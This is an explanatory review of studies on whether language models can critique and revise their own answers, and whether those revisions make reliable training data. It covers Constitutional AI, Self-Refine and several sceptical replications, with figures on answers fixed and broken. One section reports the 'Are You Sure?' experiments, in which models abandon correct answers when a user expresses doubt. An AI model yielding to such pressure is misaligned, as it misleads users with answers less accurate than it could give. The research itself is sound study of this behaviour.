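# How reliable language model self-critique and self-revision are as a training signal

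## How self-critique and self-revision become training data

Developers first train a large language model to continue text from a very large collection, then train it further to shape how it replies to people, including which requests it turns down, how it sets out its reasoning and what tone it takes. This later training needs examples of good replies, or judgements about which of two replies is better, and paid workers have traditionally supplied them. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and on hard questions the workers may not know which reply is right.

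A language model can generate training data by drafting an answer, describing what is wrong with it (a self-critique), and writing a new version (a self-revision). Developers train on the results without anyone checking the individual answers. Whether that is wise depends on how often the critiques are right, how often the revision is better than the draft, and how much the mistakes matter when thousands of examples are combined in training.

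### One cycle, step by step

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes the best-known version and illustrates the cycle with a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers started with a model that had been trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless, and it recommended an invented app. They then added a fixed instruction to the conversation, asking for specific ways in which the response was harmful, unethical or illegal. The model wrote that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. A second fixed instruction asked for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the new response advised strongly against the hacking and warned of legal trouble.

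In the last step, the researchers removed the draft and the critique and joined the revised reply to the original question, so the finished example looks as if the model had answered well at the first attempt. Because the critique isn't in the example, it can affect training only through the revision, and a muddled critique does no harm if the revision comes out well.

The finished example has the same form as the original exchange, so the cycle can be repeated on it. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, each a differently worded pair of instructions for critique and revision, and drew one at random for every round. They also tried requesting revisions without a critique, which they called direct revisions to distinguish them from critiqued revisions.

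### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

The flaw in the wifi answer is easy to see, but an error in the answer to a long arithmetic problem is harder to spot. "Self-correction" there requires the model to detect that the answer contains an error, locate the step where it occurs, and repair it. A model may be able to do some of these but not others.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and correcting errors separately. They asked five models to identify the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning, or to report that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right about 53% of the time, on puzzles where human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly. They then gave one model, PaLM 2, the true location of its own first mistake and had it redo the reasoning from that point. This corrected between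 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the restart point was random. Newer models have long since replaced these, but *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) still reports trouble locating errors, even when the model is given the reference solution.

Repair can be difficult even when a model is correctly told that its answer is wrong. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small model, repaired only 16.9% of its wrong answers when told they were wrong and asked to try again. Hints from a separately trained error detector about where to look raised the figure to 19.9%.

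Models can also correct errors without detecting them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), Claude 3 Haiku flagged 15 of 148 of its own wrong answers when asked to judge them, but corrected 43 when asked to check and correct them, presumably because it solved some problems again without noticing the mistake. The study is small and its models are old. One of its main claims, that hints about the error's location hurt every model, also seems to conflict with its own results table, where DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8 out of 30 with hints.

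To detect errors reliably, a critic must flag wrong answers and leave right ones alone. Much of the damage comes from criticizing right answers. On the materials-science questions in *MatSciBench* (2025), a round of self-correction by five models without extended reasoning made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had objected to something correct.

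### Where the feedback comes from

The critique and revision cycle uses only the model and some instructions. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) called this intrinsic self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. External feedback comes from a source outside the model, such as a program that runs the model's code, a search engine, another model or a person. Oracle feedback uses the correct answer, for instance to decide when to stop revising.

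Oracle feedback can make a method look far better than it is. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 200 grade-school maths problems, and it solved 191 at the first attempt. When the researchers used the correct answers as an oracle to decide which solutions needed another try, the score rose to 195. When GPT-4 had to decide for itself, the score fell to 183 after one round. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the oracle procedure never retries a right answer, so it cannot spoil one, and its gain must come from repairing exactly four of the nine errors. Without the oracle, GPT-4 spoiled at least eight right answers and perhaps as many as 17.

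The instructions can also give the model a subtler kind of help. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* that in work like Constitutional AI, the initial prompt doesn't ask for a harmless answer. The critique request then adds information about what the researchers want, and a better initial prompt might have worked just as well. This is a fair complaint if the method is meant to test whether a model can correct its best effort. It counts less against using the method to make training data, because the aim there is to train the model to behave as desired without being asked each time.

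### Four ways to train on the output

The simplest way to use revisions as training data is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further to reproduce example answers. Bai and colleagues did this with their revised replies. This method treats every revision as an example to reproduce, whether it is good or bad.

Developers can also keep the draft and combine it with the revision to form a preference pair, which is two answers to one prompt with a label marking the better one. The label needs no separate judgment because the revision is assumed to be better. Developers can then use many such pairs to train a preference model, which scores new answers. Constitutional AI also uses a preference model, but for its harmlessness pairs, Bai and colleagues sampled two new answers from the fine-tuned model and had a model choose between them based on a written principle.

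In filtering, the model samples answers and judges them, and only those that pass go into the training set, without being rewritten. The judgement can also be turned into a score that serves as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from the model's own judgement or from a preference model trained on such judgements. Kamoi and colleagues list examples of self-evaluation used to create training data and used directly as a training signal.

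Errors affect training differently across these uses. A bad revision in a fine-tuning set is one bad example among many. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps adjusting towards whatever the scorer overrates, so a consistent scoring error can gradually produce a recurring pattern in the model's replies. Bai and colleagues saw something similar when they trained for too long, as stock phrases of reassurance spread through the replies.

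### Counting fixes and breaks

Some simple arithmetic shows when revision pays. Let p be the share of answers that are right before revision. Let the break rate a be the share of right answers that revision makes wrong, and the fix rate b the share of wrong answers that it makes right. Of the right answers, a fraction 1 − a survives; of the wrong ones, a fraction b comes good. Accuracy after one round is therefore

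p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

and revision helps only if (1 − p)b is larger than pa. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived this formula with slightly different quantities, and Reitich gives it as an exact identity: it holds for any set of questions on which someone has recorded the outcome before and after.

With a break rate of 0.05 and a fix rate of 0.10, a model that starts at 0.50 accuracy rises to 0.525, but one that starts at 0.80 falls to 0.78. The turning point is the fix rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which here is two thirds. Above it, so few answers are wrong that revision breaks more answers than it fixes. Reitich notes that at 95% accuracy the fix rate must be more than 19 times the break rate for revision to help, so no fix rate can make up for a break rate above about 5.3%.

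Measured rates vary widely. In the table below, the figures for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, come from Yang and colleagues. The figures for BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, are calculated from counts that *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports for more recent models on BBEH's multiple-choice questions.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Break rate | Fix rate | Fix rate needed to break even | Accuracy after |
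|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 71.0% | 8.3% | 44.9% | 20% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 93.6% | 3.2% | 23.9% | 47% | 92.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 37.9% | 19.6% | 20% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH | 84.0% | 3.5% | 25.0% | 18% | 85.1% |

GPT-4 Turbo changed a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones than the much weaker Llama model did, but its accuracy still fell because it had many more right answers to begin with. Claude Haiku 4.5 had plenty of errors to fix but changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones. The net changes on BBEH are small, and Gemini's gain was not statistically significant. Final accuracy alone would show little of how many answers changed between right and wrong.

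Prompting a model to fix more wrong answers can also make it break more correct ones. When Yang and colleagues used a prompt that pressed Llama 3 8B to look for faults, its average fix rate over three benchmarks rose from 29% to 49%, but its break rate also rose, from 9% to 32%. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered both rates. Reitich therefore treats the two rates as properties of a particular prompt on a particular set of questions, and warns against applying them to another set without measuring again.

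Formatting can distort measurements of self-revision. A program usually reads the final answer out of the model's text, and it marks a badly formatted draft wrong even if the answer is correct. If the revision repeats the same answer in the proper format, it counts as a fix even though the model corrected no reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates out these cases for small and mid-sized models and attributes nearly all of the difference between apparent gain and apparent loss to formatting.

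In training, this arithmetic matters most for preference pairs. Suppose developers label every revision as the better answer, and revision again breaks 5% of right answers and fixes 10% of wrong ones. At 50% accuracy, 100 questions yield 5 fixes and 2.5 breaks, so a third of the pairs in which correctness changed are mislabeled. At 80% accuracy, there are 2 fixes and 4 breaks, so two thirds are mislabeled. The remaining pairs, more than 90 of every 100, contain two right answers or two wrong ones, so training on them rewards whatever else tends to distinguish a revision from a draft, such as its length or caution.

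Filtering avoids this problem. If the model rejects a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, the remaining answers will be better on average than the full set, whatever the starting accuracy. For example, if a model is right 80% of the time and rejects 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, about 84% of the remaining answers are right. However, this also discards 8 right answers out of every 100 generated.

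The wifi example is the opposite case, because Bai and colleagues deliberately chose prompts on which most first drafts were bad. "Right" here would mean something like "acceptably harmless". If only one draft in ten were acceptable and the break rate were 5%, a fix rate of about 0.6% would be enough to break even. Almost any rewriting would therefore increase the share of acceptable drafts, which is one reason why success in removing harmful content need not contradict failure in correcting mathematics.

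### Four views

Researchers disagree about how reliable self-critique and self-revision are. Bai and colleagues, among others, think a capable model can identify faults in its own answers when asked, and that its revisions can replace much human labelling. Huang and colleagues hold that on reasoning problems a model without outside feedback cannot reliably distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so asking it to revise tends to make its answers worse. Kamoi and colleagues, and later Stav and colleagues, think reliability depends on the task, and that self-critique is most promising where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Another view is that critiques and revisions can be wrong quite often and still make useful training data, provided the revisions are better than the drafts on average.

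## The view that models can improve their own answers

The optimistic view is that a model's first answer is often worse than the best one it could give. Many tasks have several aims, and a draft may miss one. A reply in a conversation, for example, should be relevant, informative, friendly and safe. Other tasks have aims that are hard to define in advance, such as making a program easy to read. A model that checks its draft against particular aims can find what is missing, even without new information. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a person who types "Send me the data ASAP", sees that it sounds rude, and writes something more polite.

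If this is right, revision should help most when a draft can fall short in many small ways, and least when there is one right answer and the draft is already the model's best attempt at it.

### The Self-Refine loop

Madaan and colleagues use one model for everything and don't train it further. One prompt asks for an answer, another asks for feedback on the answer, and a third asks for a new version in light of the feedback. Write M for the model, x for the task, yₜ for the answer after t revisions and fₜ for the feedback on it. The loop is then

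y₀ = M(generation prompt, x)

fₜ = M(feedback prompt, x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(revision prompt, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

The last line includes every earlier version and the feedback on it, so the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop ends when the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score, or after four rounds.

The researchers wrote many of the worked examples in each prompt, and they made the sample feedback point to a specific part of the answer and propose a concrete change. In one case, the model wrote a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. The feedback was that this was slow and could be replaced with the formula n(n+1)/2, which the revised program used.

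For conversation, the feedback prompt led the model to score a reply from 1 to 3 on each of ten qualities and explain each score in a sentence. A reply to someone interested in table tennis got 20 out of 30, losing points because it was pleasant but contained nothing about the sport. The next version recommended tutorials for beginners. The method needs no training data, but people must decide what a good answer looks like and write that into the prompts. Critics have since objected to this requirement.

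### Results on seven tasks

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, three OpenAI models that were among the strongest of early 2023. They compared each model's refined answers with its single-pass answers. Each pair in the table lists the single-pass number first and the Self-Refine number second.

| Task | What the numbers measure | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | % of comparisons won | 36.4 / 63.6 | 40.1 / 59.9 | 25.4 / 74.6 |
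| Reversing the sentiment of a review | % of comparisons won | 8.8 / 30.4 | 11.4 / 43.2 | 3.8 / 36.2 |
| Inventing an acronym for a title | % of comparisons won | 41.6 / 56.4 | 27.2 / 37.2 | 30.4 / 56.0 |
| Making code readable | % of variables with suitable names | 37.4 / 51.3 | 27.7 / 63.1 | 27.4 / 56.2 |
| Writing a sentence with 20 to 30 given words | % coverage of the words | 28.0 / 37.0 | 44.0 / 67.0 | 15.0 / 45.0 |
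| Making code faster | % of programs optimized | 14.8 / 23.0 | 23.9 / 27.5 | 27.3 / 36.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics | % of problems solved | 64.1 / 64.1 | 74.8 / 75.0 | 92.9 / 93.1 |

GPT-4's gains were statistically significant on every task except mathematics. The sentence-writing task is probably the best evidence for the optimists' argument, because a draft can easily omit one of the 30 required words and the score doesn't depend on anyone's taste. The gains in code speed are smaller, but they were also measured automatically.

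Madaan and colleagues tested whether revision helps only because the model gets several attempts. They compared one refined answer from ChatGPT with four separate answers it wrote without feedback, and human judges preferred the refined answer.

On mathematics, the loop did almost nothing. Madaan and colleagues trace this to the feedback: in 94% of cases, ChatGPT's comment on its solution was that everything looked good. A chain of reasoning can read smoothly and still contain one wrong operation. With oracle feedback, GPT-3.5 rose from 64.1% to 68.9% and GPT-4 from 92.9% to 93.8%. (An appendix on the mathematics set-up describes using the correct answers in the loop without limiting this to the oracle experiment, so it isn't clear that even the tiny gains in the table came without help.)

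*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) offers another explanation, that the Self-Refine prompts ask for desirable qualities and never check whether an answer is correct. This fits the writing tasks well but mathematics less well, because there the feedback step was supposed to look for errors in the solution.

Madaan and colleagues also examined 70 examples from mathematics and code optimization, half of them successes and half failures. Nearly all the failures came from bad feedback, which proposed an unsuitable fix in 61% of failures and gave the wrong location for the error in 33%. The model applied good feedback incorrectly in only 6%. However, a third of the successes followed feedback that was partly wrong.

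### Who judged the answers

The largest gains are on tasks scored by a judge's preference. In GPT-4's conversation result, the judge preferred the original reply in 25.4% of head-to-head comparisons and the refined reply in 74.6%. These shares don't measure how much better the refined replies were, so the result doesn't mean that a quality score tripled. On sentiment reversal, the judge preferred the original in 3.8% of comparisons and the refined version in 36.2%, and had no preference in the remaining 60%.

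The judge was usually GPT-4, so it often judged its own writing. The paper is inconsistent about which model was the judge, since an appendix lists a version of GPT-3.5 for conversation. Madaan and colleagues report that GPT-4's preferences correlated well with human ones, at 82% for sentiment, 71% for conversation and 68% for acronyms.

The researchers themselves were the human judges. They compared 150 pairs of answers for each of these three tasks without knowing which method had produced which answer. They preferred the refined version in 75% of the sentiment pairs and the single-pass version in 21%. The figures were 48% and 20% for conversation, and 45% and 12% for acronyms. The rest were ties. In a separate comparison of 100 GPT-4 conversations, the refined reply won 54, lost 16 and tied 30. These results agree with the automatic ones. However, the researchers also describe the refined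 replies as generally more elaborate, and a judge who likes longer, livelier answers would favour them whether or not they fixed a real fault in the draft.

The results for sentiment reversal depend heavily on the measure used. When the researchers ran a standard sentiment classifier on GPT-3.5's output, the single-pass rewrites already had the right sentiment 100% of the time when the target was positive and 92% when it was negative. Self-Refine raised the second figure only to 93.6%. Most of what the judges rewarded must have been stronger and more colourful language, which was also one of the researchers' aims. In one example, the feedback on a review that called the food "atrocious" was that it was very negative but should be made even more negative.

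The code readability task isn't quite self-revision, because the model started from hard-to-read programs in a collection of competition code, not from its own drafts. On one narrow measure, it did about as well as people. Human annotators rewrote 60 of the programs, and 65% of the variables in their versions had meaningful names, compared with 63% to 70% for Self-Refine, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the feedback.

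### From better answers to training data

Self-Refine leaves the model unchanged, so the loop has to run again to improve each new answer. Bai and colleagues had already tried to make the improvement permanent by training on the revisions. They started with 42,496 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful replies, and used a model to write 140,335 similar ones. For each of the 182,831 prompts, a model trained only to be helpful wrote a reply, then critiqued and revised it four times, producing about 730,000 revisions in total.

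The researchers used revisions from all four rounds as training examples, without selecting the good ones. They fine-tuned a model that had learned only to continue text, rather than the helpful model that had written the replies. Training only on answers to provocative questions could have made the new model less useful for ordinary requests, so they also included two of the helpful model's answers to each of 135,296 ordinary prompts.

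Crowdworkers then judged the result by talking with the models and choosing between replies from two of them at each turn. Bai and colleagues turned these choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess and estimate strength from wins and losses. Across all the models in the study, they collected 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness.

The model trained on revisions was more harmless than the helpful-only model, which had written all of them. This is the optimists' most important result, because the improvement came without anyone labelling replies as harmful or harmless. But the new model was still more harmful than one trained with human harmlessness labels, and it was less helpful than either of them. On this evidence, self-revision could replace some of the human labelling for harmlessness but not all of it.

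Crowdworkers were told that when two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objection over one that dodged the question. Models trained on the older human labels tended to dodge, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the instruction lowered those models' harmlessness ratings. The human-labelled model still scored higher than the revision-trained one, so its real advantage in avoiding harm may have been larger than the ratings show.

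Both comparison models had gone through reinforcement learning, while the revision-trained model had only imitated examples. Some of its shortfall may therefore come from the training method rather than the quality of the revisions. Bai and colleagues intended the revision stage mainly to give reinforcement learning a better starting point. After that second stage, their models were rated more harmless than the one trained on human labels, but the training signal came from a model choosing between two answers, not rewriting them.

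The researchers scored the revisions with a preference model trained on human judgements, and no crowdworkers rated them directly. The revisions scored higher than the drafts for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness. The samples the researchers read also suggested that revisions were usually less harmful, even though the critiques were often inaccurate.

Developers still build training data from revisions, sometimes with more checking. *R2-Write* (2026) describes a procedure for open-ended writing. A judge model scores each draft against a rubric and gives feedback, and a writer model revises until the score is high enough or it reaches a set number of rounds. The training examples keep the writer's reflections on what to change, whereas Bai and colleagues removed the critiques. The procedure is less simple than self-critique because the judge helps determine what is wrong and when the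 text is good enough.

### Tests on newer models

Optimists expect revision to work on tasks with many aims. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 such tasks. One of the researchers, Sean Welleck, had also worked on Self-Refine. The tasks include bar exam questions, humanities essays, mathematics and science. Each has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and GPT-4.1 judged whether an answer met each one. The models could revise up to four times without feedback and decided when to stop.

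The gains were small. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best performer, met every criterion on 29.5% of problems at first and on 31.3% at the end. GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%. This measure is strict, since an answer that goes from meeting five of ten criteria to meeting nine still counts as a failure. The share of individual criteria met gives partial credit. On that measure, GPT-5 rose from 53.4% to 58.6%, while Gemini fell from 72.5% to 71.4%.

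All 13 models without extended reasoning met fewer criteria after revising than before. Of the 11 commercial reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, 8 met more, though usually by only a point or two. Results also varied by subject. The share of law problems on which Claude Opus 4.1 fully satisfied the checklist rose by 7.8 percentage points after revision, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's share rose by 5 points, while both models gained little in mathematics and statistics. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. Lee and colleagues caution that different prompts or settings could change these results, and that small gains on their benchmark don't prove that models lack the ability to refine.

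A further experiment supports that caution. When the researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the checklist and asked it to revise, its success rate rose from 29.5% to 75.8%. Llama 3.1 70B, an older and much weaker model, went from 4.7% to 48.2%. The models could make most of the improvements once they knew what to aim for, but they didn't work that out on their own. When the researchers revealed only half of a checklist, models fixed those points but made little progress on the rest.

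These results are therefore closer to those of Madaan and colleagues than they first appear. Self-Refine's conversation prompts also listed the qualities of a good reply, so the model didn't have to generate that list. But "engaging" and "informative" apply to almost any conversation, whereas Lee and colleagues drew most of their checklists from reference answers to each problem. Some of the jump to 75.8% may come from hints about the answer itself. A developer generating training data can easily supply general aims like those in Self-Refine or Constitutional AI, but a checklist for each problem requires a person or another model that can already specify what a good answer contains.

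## The view that models cannot correct their own reasoning

Sceptics ask why a model that can recognize an error in its answer would make the error in the first place. The same model writes the answer and the critique, and the request for a critique gives it no new information about the problem. Huang and colleagues argue that if the model is well trained and the prompt is carefully written, the first answer should already be about the best it can give. Adding a request for a critique to the prompt can then steer the model away from a good answer.

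"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" limits its claim to reasoning. It accepts that self-correction can change the style of a reply or make it safer, because a model can often tell that a reply is inappropriate even when it can't tell that its reasoning is wrong.

### Scores with and without the answer key

Earlier researchers had reported large gains on reasoning tests, and Huang and colleagues reran two of their methods, RCI and Reflexion. They used GSM8K, CommonSenseQA and HotpotQA. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA questions require several facts, which the model had to recall from memory. The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on all of GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, with more than 1,200 questions each, and the other models on samples of 200. They used only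 100 questions from HotpotQA.

Both earlier methods relied on an oracle to decide when to stop. The table compares them with a version in which the model made that decision itself. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Model and test | First answer | With oracle | One round, no oracle | Two rounds, no oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
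| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | not tested | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | not tested | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | not tested | 43.5 | 36.5 |
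| Llama 2 70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | not tested | 37.5 | 36.5 |

The largest oracle gain, GPT-3.5's on CommonSenseQA, could occur without any reasoning. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* that anyone who learns which answers are wrong can solve a multiple-choice question by elimination. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so guessing randomly among the untried ones would correct a quarter of the errors on the first retry and a third of the rest on the second, or half in total. Guessing alone would therefore raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%.

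Without the oracle, no model finished above its starting score. Some of the drops were small (one point on a 200-question sample is two questions), but GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA fell by half in a single round. Huang and colleagues also tried three differently worded critique requests on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and none produced a gain. With the mildest, a request to verify the answer and explain, GPT-4 Turbo got just one fewer question right on GSM8K, but Llama 2's score on the same test fell about 20 points after two rounds.

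### How right answers become wrong

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its original answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. One problem asked how much a man spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, but when told to find problems with its answer, it reported a nonexistent mistake and gave a wrong answer.

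The wrong options in CommonSenseQA often have some connection to the question, so it is easy to argue for one of them. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question that asks where to find a snake in tall grass. GPT-3.5 first chose "field". When asked to find problems with its answer, it noted that snakes also live in forests, which is true but irrelevant to the question, and changed its answer to "tropical forest".

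### Extra attempts and better first prompts

Huang and colleagues found two further faults in earlier studies. One is that these studies unfairly compared revised answers with single answers, even though one round of critique and revision takes three calls to the model and two rounds take five. To make a fairer comparison, Huang and colleagues tested multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticize each other's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 produced nine responses in a debate and solved 83.0% of GSM8K, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. Sampling nine separate answers and taking the most common one (self-consistency) solved 88.2%, and even three samples were enough to reach 82.5%.

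This result also weakens the sceptics' opening argument. If a vote among nine samples adds more than 11 points, a single answer is often well short of the best the model can do. Voting brought out better answers more effectively than criticism did, so this evidence suggests that a developer who can generate nine responses per question would get better training examples by keeping the majority answer.

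The other fault is a weak first prompt. In the Self-Refine task of writing a sentence with 20 to 30 given words, the original prompt didn't clearly say that the model had to use all of them. This requirement became clear only in the feedback. When Huang and colleagues put it in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the words at the first attempt, compared with the 67% that Self-Refine had reached after revision. Revising these new drafts with Self-Refine lowered coverage to 75.1%.

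That weakens what had looked like the strongest Self-Refine result. It also suggests a way to make training data for tasks like this one with less compute. A developer can skip critique and revision, generate answers with the fuller prompt, and then remove the added instruction from the finished examples.

Kamoi and colleagues found similar problems across the research published up to May 2024. For example, some Self-Refine prompts for first drafts contained worked examples with the wrong target labels, while the revision prompts had correct ones. Their survey separates three questions that earlier papers often treated as one: whether a model can improve its best first answer unaided, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the final result beats other methods using similar compute. They found no reliable evidence that models can improve their answers unaided in general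 tasks, only in a few tasks where answers are unusually easy to check. They also caution that most of these studies used simple critique prompts, so better prompts might give better results.

### Puzzles that a program can check

Stechly and colleagues thought that tests such as GSM8K were too easy to be informative, and that models might have memorized some of the questions. They generated new problems or chose puzzles with many possible solutions, and used programs that could check any proposed solution with certainty.

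Stechly and colleagues challenged a common argument for self-critique, that checking a solution is easier than finding one. In graph colouring, for example, you have to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring can be hard, but checking one only requires looking at each connection in turn. They doubt that this difference matters to a language model. If a model works mainly by retrieving something close to what it saw in training, a problem's formal difficulty is a poor predictor of how well the model will do on it.

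The researchers tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. Blocksworld asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with misleading names for the actions, such as "succumb". GPT-4 criticized and revised its own solutions for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, the checking program replaced GPT-4 as the critic, or they repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer. The last column of the table comes from a separate test of GPT-4's judgement.

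| Task | One answer | Self-critique | Program reports only right or wrong | Program reports the first error | Same question up to 15 times | Valid solutions GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 97.1% |

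GPT-4 solved few graph colouring problems, and with self-critique it lost almost all of those successes, because it rejected nearly every valid colouring and replaced it with a worse one. Its critiques cited connections that weren't in the graph. In the Game of 24, it sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equalled 24 but still marked it wrong.

On most of the puzzles, repeating the question worked about as well as giving feedback. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from having many guesses and a reliable checker, and that the content of the feedback adds little. Blocksworld doesn't fit this conclusion well, because GPT-4 solved 87 problems when the program identified the first error, compared with 60 when it reported only that the plan was wrong. Blocksworld is also the only task on which self-critique helped.

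In the judgement test, 118 of 500 proposed colourings (24%) were valid. GPT-4 accepted 30, of which only 5 (17%) were valid, so filtering by its judgement would have made a training set worse. In Blocksworld, 31% of the proposed plans were valid, compared with 67% of those GPT-4 accepted, so the same model would have been a useful filter there.

### Repair without detection

Tyen and colleagues' experiments on locating errors help explain these failures. GPT-4 scored about 53%, but it was looking for mistakes in reasoning that PaLM 2 had written, so this wasn't strictly a test of self-critique. When PaLM 2 checked its own reasoning, it scored no more than 25% with any prompt. When asked to judge each step separately, the models more often reported mistakes in reasoning that contained none.

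PaLM 2 could repair a mistake when given its location, which partly answers the sceptics' question. A model may be able to do a step correctly and still fail to detect its own error in that step. Even with perfect location information, though, revision made up to 11% of right answers wrong, depending on the task. These answers had rested on faulty reasoning, and redoing the faulty step changed them.

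Tyen and colleagues deliberately chose a test set in which most answers were wrong, which makes revision look more useful than it would be for a strong model. On the task of tracking shuffled objects, they calculate that their method would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. They also simulated less reliable information about where the mistake was. On most tasks, the method repaired a larger share of wrong answers than it spoiled of right ones once the location was correct about 60 to 70% of the time. A small model they trained to find mistakes outperformed prompted PaLM 2 on four of five tasks but didn't reach that accuracy.

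### Changing an answer under pressure

Models may also change an answer because someone appears to doubt it. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) asked ten models questions with a fixed set of possible answers and challenged every reply, right or wrong. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. The average fall ranged from about 1 point for Cohere's Command-XL, which started with low scores on several tasks, to 35 points for Claude 1.3.

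The wording of the challenge mattered a great deal. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered accuracy by about 7 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 23. Laban and colleagues attribute the changes to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with what the user seems to think. Because the challenge came from a simulated user, the experiment may also measure this tendency, not just a model's ability to check its work. A developer's critique prompt can create the same problem if it implies that the answer is wrong.

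All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so their changes weren't random. GPT-4, for example, showed some ability to tell them apart, changing 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points because it had started at 88.4%, with far more right answers to change than wrong ones. Changing right answers lowered its accuracy by about 9 points, and it would have gained back only 3.5 even if every wrong answer it changed had become right.

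### Neutral prompts and zero temperature

Liu and colleagues argue that much of the damage came from Huang and colleagues' prompts and settings. Telling a model to find problems implies that there are some. Liu and colleagues instead asked the model to verify whether the response gave the most appropriate answer. They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero, because a random choice can make a yes-or-no verdict wrong.

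Defenders of self-correction reply to sceptics that a model can give a wrong answer even when it has the relevant knowledge. They argue that writing out a check gives the model more reasoning to draw on when it answers again, much as asking it to think step by step does for its first answer.

The table gives average accuracy over six tests, weighted by the number of questions.

| Model | Before revision | After the "find problems" prompt | After the neutral prompt |
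|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.1% | 80.5% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 74.8% |

The neutral prompt eliminated nearly all the losses, which shows that the large losses in earlier tests aren't an unavoidable result of revision. The gains are statistically significant but are about one point at most. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5's gain was one question out of 1,221. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, voting among three samples, which takes the same number of model calls, raised GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K by nearly 6 points.

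Temperature seems to matter less than the prompt. When Liu and colleagues raised the temperature, GPT-3.5 lost accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo was hardly affected. Huang and colleagues had already run GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 at zero temperature, and both still got worse after revising their answers.

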